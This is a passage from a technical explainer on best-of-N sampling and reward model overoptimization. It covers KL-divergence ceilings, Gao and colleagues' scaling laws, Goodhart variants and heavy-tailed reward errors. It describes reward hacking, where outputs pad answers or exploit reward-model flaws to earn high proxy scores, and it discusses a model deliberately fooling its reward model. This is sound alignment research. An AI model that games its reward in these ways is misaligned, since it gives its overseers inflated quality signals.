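When there are only a few possible outputs, best-of-N selection can earn much less reward than the optimum for the same divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the expected score from 0.086 to 0.239, but a tilt with the same divergence reaches 0.318. Best-of-4 raises the probability of the second-best output from 20% to 50%, because that output outscores the most common one. Tilting leaves it at about 19% and moves probability to the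 best output, which scores five times as high. Best-of-N gets close to the optimum only at around N = 50, when the samples nearly always include the best output.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how much this matters for real models, using a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model that answers prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. For each, they estimated the ceiling from 10,000 outputs per prompt and compared it with best-of-N selection for N up to 10,000. Selection was on or near the ceiling throughout. PPO and GRPO, which are forms of reinforcement learning, and DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, all fell well below it, even after the researchers searched for good settings.

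This is the best evidence that best-of-N selection uses divergence efficiently in practice. It is less conclusive at high divergence, because the estimated ceiling is a weighted average of sampled scores and so can't exceed the best of the 10,000 samples, while the true ceiling can. The result also doesn't show that best-of-N uses compute efficiently, since approaching the ceiling at high divergence took almost 10,000 samples per prompt.

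### When scores are not normally distributed

The σ√(2K) ceiling depends on how often the base policy produces very high scores. The table below shows the expected gain from best-of-N selection for four distributions, in units of each distribution's standard deviation.

| N | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
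| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.91 |

**Bounded scores.** If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the winner's expected score equals its win rate, N/(N + 1), which is 0.990 for a hundred draws and 0.999 for a thousand. Going from a hundred draws to a thousand therefore raises the expected score by less than 0.01, while adding 2.3 nats of divergence. No method could add much more, since only 0.01 was left to gain. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any scores between 0 and R, the gain is at most R√(K/2). This bound is informative only for small K. In this example, it already allows a gain of 0.56 at N = 4, although the largest possible gain is 0.5.

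**Exponential tails.** If the probability of a score above s is e^(−s), the mean and standard deviation are both 1. The expected gain is then 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which grows like log N. Once N is large, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 standard deviations, and the gain is roughly proportional to the divergence. For such cases, Mroueh adds a term to the ceiling, making it σ√(2K) + cK, where c depends on how heavy the tail is.

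Best-of-N selection is noticeably less efficient than tilting when rewards are exponentially distributed. Tilting stretches the distribution, and a gain of g requires a divergence of g − log(1 + g) nats. At the divergence of best-of-100, tilting gains 5.48, which is the maximum, and selection gains 4.19, or 76% of it. The tilted policy sometimes returns outputs with scores of 15 or 20, which best-of-100 almost never returns.

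**Heavier tails.** In the power-law example, the probability of a score above s is 1/s³ for s of at least 1. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The winner's expected score is close to 1.35 × N^(1/3), so a thousand times as many draws give a score about ten times as high. Each added nat multiplies the winner's score by about 1.4, so the gain per nat grows even though the gain per draw still shrinks.

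With such a tail, the expected score has no upper limit, even for a small K. Suppose we raise the total probability of outputs scoring above a high threshold s from 1/s³ to ε. The KL divergence is then at most 3ε log s nats. With K = 1 nat and s = 1,000, ε can be 4.8%, so these outputs contribute at least 48 to the expected score. A higher threshold requires a smaller ε, but s grows faster than ε shrinks, so this contribution can be made arbitrarily large. Exponential tilting isn't defined here, because the average of e^(tr) is infinite for every positive t.

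A real language model with a limit on output length has finitely many outputs, so their scores have a maximum, but it may be far above any score in a sample. Mroueh points out that reward models usually end in a linear layer, which puts no fixed upper limit on the score.

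## What happens to true quality as N grows against an imperfect reward model?

Before 2022, several projects saw quality fall after they optimized a reward model too hard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They found that true reward rises with N, peaks and then declines, and that a formula with two constants describes the whole curve.

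### A reward model in place of people

Human judgments had been too expensive for a careful measurement because the differences are small, so each point on the curve takes many comparisons, and fitting a curve takes many points. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a gold reward model in place of human judges. This 6-billion-parameter model came from InstructGPT, the company's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions.

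The experiment had four steps:

1. A base policy, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the researchers labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept a tenth for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the comparisons.
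4. They optimized each proxy, either by best-of-N selection or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score of the results.

Like human preference labels, the proxies' training labels showed only which response won, not by how much. But they were cleaner than human labels because the response with the higher gold score always won. The researchers also tried choosing winners at random, using the probabilities given by the gold model, but the results were noisier.

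A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so they shifted each model's scores so that the base policy averaged zero. They also rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation better than the average unselected response.

### One pool of outputs for every N

Gao and colleagues estimated the winner's average gold score with the subset method described earlier, which gives a figure for every N from one pool of m outputs. They took the exact formula from Nakano and colleagues, who had used it for WebGPT.

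A program doesn't have to list the subsets. It sorts the pool by proxy reward, from rank 1 (lowest) to rank m (highest). The output at rank i wins a subset if the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 outputs below it, so the share of subsets that it wins is

weight of rank i = C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(m, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each output's gold score by its weight and adding up the results gives the estimate. For the four answers about the sky, the weights at N = 2 are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The estimated true quality is (0 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 2) / 6, or 4.7, as before.

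The estimate is unbiased because any N members of the pool, chosen without regard to their scores, are N independent draws from the base policy. It becomes less precise as N approaches m. At N = m there is only one subset, so a single output per prompt determines the result. Neighboring points on the curve also depend on many of the same outputs, so the curve can be smooth even when the errors are large.

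Even with this estimator, large N requires a lot of compute. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took them about 700 hours of computing on a data-center GPU.

### One question at increasing N

Gao and colleagues print the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

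| N | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about buying clams and mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water through | 0.95 | 0.55 |

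Ten draws are enough to find the right answer. With thirty, selection replaces it with a wrong answer that the proxy scores much higher, and the right answer is never selected again. The gold score falls and then rises again, which is typical of single questions. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

The last row also shows a weakness in the gold model, which scores the pothole slightly higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far a small reward model's scores diverge from those of a large one, which are also sometimes wrong, as outputs are optimized against the small one.

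### The fitted law

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, computed from log N − (N − 1)/N. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score after best-of-N selection follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data for a given proxy. Multiplying out gives R = α√KL − β × KL. The first term is a gain with the same square-root shape as the ceiling for normally distributed scores. If gold scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1 for every prompt, that ceiling would limit α to √2, or about 1.41. The second term is a loss proportional to the divergence itself. The square root grows faster at first, but the loss always overtakes it eventually.

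The peak is where the slope of R with respect to d is zero:

1. The slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β.
2. Squaring gives the KL divergence at the peak, α²/4β².
3. Putting d = α/2β back into the law gives the height of the peak, α²/4β.

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but by the law this is the location of the maximum.)

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are not fitted to data, the peak is at d = 2.5. This corresponds to 6.25 nats, or an N of about 1,400.

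| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain, αd | Loss, βd² | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 2.00 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 2.56 | 1.02 |

The curve is very flat near its peak when plotted against N. A hundred draws give 94% of the best possible gold score, and the next 1,300 add only 0.07. Overshooting the peak is also fairly harmless in this example. The gold score returns to zero, the level of an unselected output, at 25 nats, which is four times the divergence at the peak and would take about 200 billion draws.

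The N at which the peak occurs, however, is very sensitive to the constants, because N grows exponentially with the divergence. Reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 1,400 draws to about 180,000. Raising β by just 5%, from 0.2 to 0.21, moves it down to about 800. A researcher can therefore predict the height of the peak much more reliably than its location. This is less of a problem because the curve is flat near the peak, so an N that is off by a factor of two barely changes the gold score.

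### Testing the law on unseen data

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curves fitted to the earlier data predicted the new gold scores well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data, because a formula with two free constants can fit many curves after the fact.

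This prediction was made in advance, so it is stronger evidence than a good fit. It extends to 60 times as many draws, but d, the variable in the law, increases only from 2.4 to 3.2. The test doesn't show whether the loss keeps growing in the same way at 20 or 50 nats, which best-of-N selection cannot reach in practice.

Gao and colleagues found the formula by trying different forms on their data rather than deriving it from theory first. In the Alignment Forum post announcing the results, leogao called the fit surprisingly good and suspected it had deeper theoretical reasons.

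Oddly, the proxy scores were harder to predict than the gold scores. They looked roughly proportional to d but curved slightly, so a straight line fitted them poorly. Fitting the gold formula to them gave a much smaller β and predictions that were too low at high divergence.

Coste and colleagues reproduced the general pattern with models that anyone can download. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They went up to N = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. They also ran the experiment with a quarter of the preference labels reversed, since human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

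### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies did better. With 90,000 training comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, β fell steadily as the proxy grew. Both constants followed roughly logarithmic trends, so each tenfold increase in the proxy's parameters changed each of them by a roughly fixed amount. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the highest gold score achievable with a proxy of a given size.

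More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and selecting with them hardly improved the gold score. A model that always gives two responses equal scores has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the test loss to 0.686, and training four times on the same comparisons reduced it only to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

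Above the threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues expected larger models to need fewer comparisons to reach the threshold, but found no clear sign of this. They warned that this finding contradicted other results at OpenAI and might be peculiar to their setup. They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to selection, whether a larger model or more data produced that loss.

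α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data, and the researchers gave no formula for the relationship. Aouad and colleagues studied it in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and so at almost the same N. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. These results are surprising because a more capable language model might be expected to find the flaws in a reward model sooner. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

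Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a recent experiment suggests the result may not hold for every kind of training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using a 32-billion-parameter gold model to measure progress and a smaller model to judge pairs of drafts. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the gold score of the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, peaked after about 130 training steps. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 320 steps, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of the roughly 460-step run.

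This doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding. Raychev and colleagues measured optimization in training steps rather than KL divergence, so the larger policy may have moved further with each step. They also didn't test best-of-N selection. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings without such an early decline.

### What a gold model leaves out

The gold-model design makes large experiments affordable, but it ignores one source of error. People can prefer a response that merely looks right, and a gold model trained on their choices learns the same preference. Gao and colleagues measured the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model, but not the one between the gold model and what people actually want.

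The method also misses errors that the proxy and gold models share. If both overrate long answers, selecting for length raises both scores even if the answers are no better. In the published 2023 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues concluded that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization. They expected it to miss more as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. Large proxies could therefore appear better partly because they resemble the gold model.

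Nakano and colleagues estimated the quality of selected WebGPT answers with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to N = 64, but the researchers expected them to become too optimistic at larger N, because selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too.

In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, for example, the gold model gave high ratings to one trained policy even though 94% of its stories opened with the same line. It also rated policies trained with verdict-only judges above those trained with reasoning judges in seven of eight settings. When a different, larger model compared samples from two of those settings, it chose the verdict-only sample in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

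The original experiment also used one family of models and one set of instructions, although Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves with WebGPT. None of their policies was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the law might not hold for models that are.

### The same proxies under reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also optimized the proxies by reinforcement learning, using PPO. The gold score again rose and fell, but a different law fitted it best:

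R = d(α − β log d).

The loss inside the brackets now grows with the logarithm of d instead of d, so the gold score declines more gently. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × e^(α/β − 1). It falls back to zero at e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-N selection.

The formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d) to avoid this, but it predicted unseen data worse. A power of d also worked, but it needed a third constant, and the best-fitting exponents were so small that the curve was close to the logarithmic one. The evidence for this law is also weaker, because they chose it after seeing all the data. But it seems to apply more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024)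 examines methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The same formula, fitted to win rates judged by GPT-4, had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection, both to reach peak true quality and to decline from it. In the reproduction by Coste and colleagues, most PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, but some exceeded it. Best-of-N selection would need more than 10^65 draws to reach 150 nats.

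Best-of-N selection always starts from the base policy, and its divergence grows like log N. Each step of reinforcement learning instead starts from the result of the previous step. Without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, the square root of the divergence, grew roughly linearly.

Gao and colleagues used this to estimate what would happen if developers trained a fresh reward model at regular intervals. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, that distances add up, and that α and β stay the same in every round. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

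R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting the training into k rounds should add βd log k to the final gold score, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and it must fail for large k because the law breaks down when each round is very short.

### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Developers often add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, hoping that a model kept close to its starting point will exploit the reward model less. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the divergence training had reached. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, with the same gold score as an unpenalized run stopped at that point. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

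Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues' measurements don't support that, though they come from a single combination of policy and reward model, each with 1.2 billion parameters. Coste and colleagues' results are consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping. With a single reward model and noisy labels, a penalty strong enough to keep the gold score from declining also held it well below what other methods reached.

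Some developers have since dropped the KL penalty for tasks where fixed rules check the answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note, citing Gao and colleagues, that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. They instead steered training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the model would lower the score a lot. This worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments with reward models, rule-based checks and language-model judges.

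### Why KL divergence cannot rank different methods

A training run at 10 nats does not necessarily optimize as hard as best-of-60,000, even though both measure about 10 nats. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and added that "not all nats are equal."

In WebGPT, best-of-64 selection improved answers more than reinforcement learning did, although its extra browsing probably helped. Best-of-64 used at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence, while reinforcement learning of the largest model ran to about 12 nats.

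The mathematics explains how this can happen. The KL divergence of any optimized policy is the sum of two parts:

KL = (divergence between the distributions of scores) + (average divergence among outputs with the same score).

The second part contributes nothing to the proxy reward. For best-of-N selection, it is zero if the program breaks ties at random, because selection changes an output's probability only according to its rank. Reinforcement learning can also alter wording, format and other features that the score ignores.

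Suppose training makes a model open every response with a phrase it previously used once in a thousand responses. This produces a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, the same as best-of-2,700, even if the phrase affects neither the reward model's score nor true quality. Conversely, if training completely changes a model's behavior on one prompt in a thousand, with a divergence of 20 nats on that prompt, the average divergence is only 0.02 nats, which would look negligible even if the new behavior were harmful.

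Divergence is no better at indicating when a reward model becomes unreliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares a KL penalty with a method that restricts training to the kinds of responses for which the reward model's predictions are valid. The second method kept improving the gold score at larger divergences, while runs with a KL penalty over-optimized the reward model at smaller ones.

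Gao and colleagues found that proxy score worked better than KL divergence for comparing selection with reinforcement learning, since both methods try to raise it. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike than they did against KL divergence. Still, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to achieve the same gold score, and it eventually reached a higher peak.

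The proxy score is also limited as a measure of optimization, because it can only compare methods that optimize the same reward model. A score of 2 from one reward model may correspond to a very different amount of optimization than a score of 2 from another. KL divergence is still useful within a single method, where Gao and colleagues found regular curves and consistent peaks using it.

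## Why does true quality stop rising and then fall?

Gao and colleagues' law describes the rise and fall of true reward but doesn't explain it. Every reward model makes errors, but many kinds of error never cause a fall. True reward falls only when errors make the highest-scoring outputs worse than the ones scored just below them.

### Random errors only slow the gain

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, that the error has nothing to do with the true reward, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An output then gets a high score partly because it is good and partly because it is lucky. The true reward and the error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each contributes half of the score:

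expected true reward of an output with proxy reward s = s/2.

Half of every improvement in the proxy is therefore real, however large N is.

| N | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The winner's score increasingly overstates its quality, but its quality keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this overstatement to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

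Gao and colleagues give the general formula for normally distributed true reward and error. The real share of any improvement is

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

If the error has nine times the variance of the true reward, only a tenth of each gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward, and the proxy puts 60% of random pairs in the right order. Even so, the best of 1,000 outputs has an expected true reward of 1.02, and more draws would raise it further. Gao and colleagues' curves did turn down, so they concluded that a different kind of noise, or something other than noise, must be involved.

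### A rare flaw can turn the curve down

The proxy in the next example is almost perfect. True reward again follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy reward equals it exactly, except that one output in 1,000 has a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −3. Such an output might repeat one paragraph until it reaches the length limit and get a high proxy reward because the reward model has learned that longer answers are better.

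A flawed output wins whenever the batch contains one, because a normal output essentially never scores 10. All N draws avoid the flaw with probability 0.999^N, and the winner is then the best of N normal outputs. Writing m for the expected maximum of N standard normal draws,

expected true reward = 0.999^N × m + (1 − 0.999^N) × (−3).

For N = 100 this is 0.905 × 2.51 − 0.095 × 3, or 1.98.

| N | Chance of a flawed output in the batch | m | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
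|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.49 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 2.25 | 2.63 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 3.22 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.24 | 7.51 | −0.71 |

True quality peaks at about N = 70, where the expected gain from another draw equals the expected loss. If the batch is still free of flaws, another draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of replacing a winner worth m with one worth −3, which lowers quality by 0.001 × (m + 3) on average. This loss barely changes with N, rising from 0.0045 at N = 10 to 0.0054 at N = 70. The gain from another normal draw shrinks quickly over the same range, from 0.048 to 0.0054. After a little over 700 draws, selection is worse than taking a single output at random.

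Beyond about 150 draws, this proxy selects worse outputs than the noisy one, even though it is far better by the usual tests. It puts 99.8% of random pairs in the right order, compared with 75% for the noisy proxy, which has equal variances. Pairwise accuracy averages over all outputs, but when N is large the result depends on very few of them.

True quality rises at first only if the base policy rarely produces the outputs that the proxy overrates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an example with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies. The first proxy overrates two bad outputs that the base policy produces with probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%. Expected true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68 at N = 8, then declines towards 0.10 as N grows. The second proxy gives its top score to a worthless output that the base policy produces half the time,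 so even best-of-2 lowers expected true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

### What another draw changes

A single curve determines whether any given proxy will cause a fall. Rank outputs by proxy reward, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at rank u, where u runs from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). The winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1), as explained earlier, so the expected true reward is

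V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N·u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 1.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive from this the effect of one more draw:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N × (1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in average true reward at rank u. The new draw matters only if it outranks the current winner. It moves the result past a given rank u if all N earlier draws fell below u, which has probability u^N, and the new one lands above it, which has probability 1 − u. The result then gains or loses whatever Q gains or loses at u. The weight u^N × (1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the hundred-and-first draw mostly depends on how quality changes around the top 1% of scores.

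None of these weights is negative, so if Q never falls, V never falls either, however inaccurate the proxy is. In the noise model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so V doesn't fall. As Wahi points out, an error that is the same for every output does no harm, however large, because selection uses only the order of the scores. A proxy can also order mediocre outputs badly without causing a fall at large N, as long as it orders the top ones well.

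True quality can therefore fall only if Q decreases somewhere, and Gui, Shao and colleagues show that whether it does can depend on how the same answers are scored. They had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, and scored them with the Tulu-3 reward model in two formats. When the reward model received both question and answer, the 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average, and accuracy showed no clear fall up to N = 256. When it received only the answers, its highest-scoring 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, and accuracy peaked at N = 4, then dropped by 6 points by N = 256. The missing question was probably not the whole cause, because the formats also differed in their chat template, and no clear fall appeared when the researchers kept the template and masked only the question.

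### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four reasons why optimization can break the statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal. The noise model and the rare flaw correspond to two of them. Answer length is a convenient example because reward models often favor long answers.

The regressional effect comes from selecting on noise. Long answers tend to be better, but some are merely long, so picking the longest yields an answer that is better than average, but by less than its length suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and describes the regressional effect as the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount a high score. In best-of-N selection, however, discounting usually changes only the predicted quality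 of the outputs. If every output's error has the same distribution, as in the noise model, discounting preserves the order of the scores, so the same output is selected.

In the extremal effect, selection reaches outputs for which the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose a reward model learned from answers of 50 to 500 words, and the longer ones really were better. It may give its highest score to a 3,000-word answer, although length stopped helping long before that. Such an answer rarely appears in four draws but may well appear in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models write very long answers even when a short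 one would have been preferable.

Causal effects arise when someone acts on the proxy directly. Informed writers produce longer and better answers, so length correlates with quality. Telling the model to write more breaks this correlation, because it adds words without adding knowledge. Best-of-N selection chooses among answers written without a length instruction and doesn't change them, so the longer ones still tend to contain more information. Selection alone therefore can't produce a causal effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, although training a model on the selected answers could, if the model learns to pad. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any feature that correlates with quality without causing it, and expected the result to look much like regressional noise.

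The adversarial effect requires an agent with goals of its own, such as a model that pads its answers to fool the reward model. Best-of-N selection doesn't create such an agent, since the base policy writes its outputs without responding to their scores. But if earlier training has taught the base policy to write answers that exploit the reward model, selection will favor those answers.

Gao and colleagues suggest that regressional noise explains why α in their law is smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and that the extremal effect is mainly responsible for β and so for the fall. They interpret the smaller β of larger reward models as greater robustness. The noise model supports their explanation of α, because it predicts a gain that grows like √KL and no fall. Their explanation of β is an inference by elimination. They didn't check whether the winning outputs lay outside the reward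 model's training range, and independent noise can also cause a fall if large errors are common enough.

### Errors with heavy tails

Suppose half of a model's outputs are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The proxy score is the true reward plus an independent error. An output that scores s is either good with an error of s − 1 or bad with an error of s, so the chance that it is good depends on how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1. The table compares a standard normal error, an exponential error (which exceeds x with probability e^(−x)) and a power-law error (which exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1).

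| Proxy reward | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 84% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 67% |
| 11 | 99.997% | 73% | 59% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error of 11 is tens of thousands of times rarer than an error of 10, so an extreme score is excellent evidence of quality. With exponential errors, an error one unit larger is always e times rarer, so the evidence stops improving as scores rise. With power-law errors, an error of 101 is almost as common as one of 100, so an extreme score is evidence of an extreme error and almost no evidence of quality.

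Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. As N grows, the true reward of the selected output approaches the best possible value if errors are normal, a lower plateau if they are exponential, and the average of unselected outputs if their tails are heavier than exponential. They also simulated heavy-tailed errors at six levels of correlation between proxy and true reward. With the four heaviest tails, true reward rose and then fell within 512 draws at every level, so a higher correlation did not prevent the fall. With the lightest tail, it was still rising at N = 512, because the eventual decline is extremely slow.

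The tail of the true reward matters too. If the true reward and the error have the same distribution, half of the proxy reward is true reward by the symmetry argument above, even if both have power-law tails. Selecting on the proxy becomes a problem when the error has a heavier tail than the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that if a power-law error has a thicker tail than the goal, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy values. With normally distributed errors, they find only a very weak Goodhart effect.

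In the best-known result on this subject, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) prove that if the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while gaining essentially no true reward. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. The proof extends the earlier power-law argument, in which outputs above a very high threshold t become slightly more common, to every heavy tail. If the total probability of these outputs rises from p to c/t, for any constant c, they contribute at least c to the expected proxy reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), which shrinks to zero as t increases because log(1/p) grows more slowly than t. A light-tailed true reward can then change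 only slightly, as the ceiling σ√(2K) shows for the normal case.

With the power-law error from the table, one output in 10^18 has an error above a million. A policy that raises this share to one in 100,000 adds 15 to the expected proxy reward at a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, so a KL penalty would hardly affect it. At that divergence, the mean of a normally distributed true reward can change by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

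The theorem holds even when the error depends on the true reward, but it shows only that these policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training to maximize reward minus a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the error and the true reward. Best-of-N selection can't produce the policy in the example at any realistic N, because it multiplies the probability of an output by at most N, and the example requires a factor of 10^13.

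Kwa and colleagues' result about strict cutoffs is more relevant to best-of-N selection. They keep only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. The expected true reward returns to the base policy's average if the error is independent of the true reward, the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and the true reward's tail is sufficiently thinner than the error's. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit.

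### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The available evidence suggests that reward model scores are mostly not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for what a language model writes.

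Sampling rarely reaches the far tail of the score distribution, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method that attackers use to break safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama's probability of producing it was around e^(−1340). A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is the opposite of the catastrophic case, in which a tiny divergence yields an enormous score.

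This evidence is limited because it covers only two small models and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tail of the whole proxy reward, not of the error alone. A thin tail in the proxy reward strongly suggests a thin tail in the error but doesn't prove it.

If the result holds more widely, the fall that Gao and colleagues observed is hard to explain, because thin-tailed errors that are independent of quality can't cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, although they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

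### Errors that depend on quality

The same feature can raise an output's score and lower its quality. Padding does this when the reward model gives longer outputs higher scores but readers don't prefer them. The outputs that the reward model overrates most are then systematically bad, as in the rare-flaw example. This is why true reward in that example fell well below the level of an unselected output, whereas independent heavy-tailed errors only bring it back down to that level.

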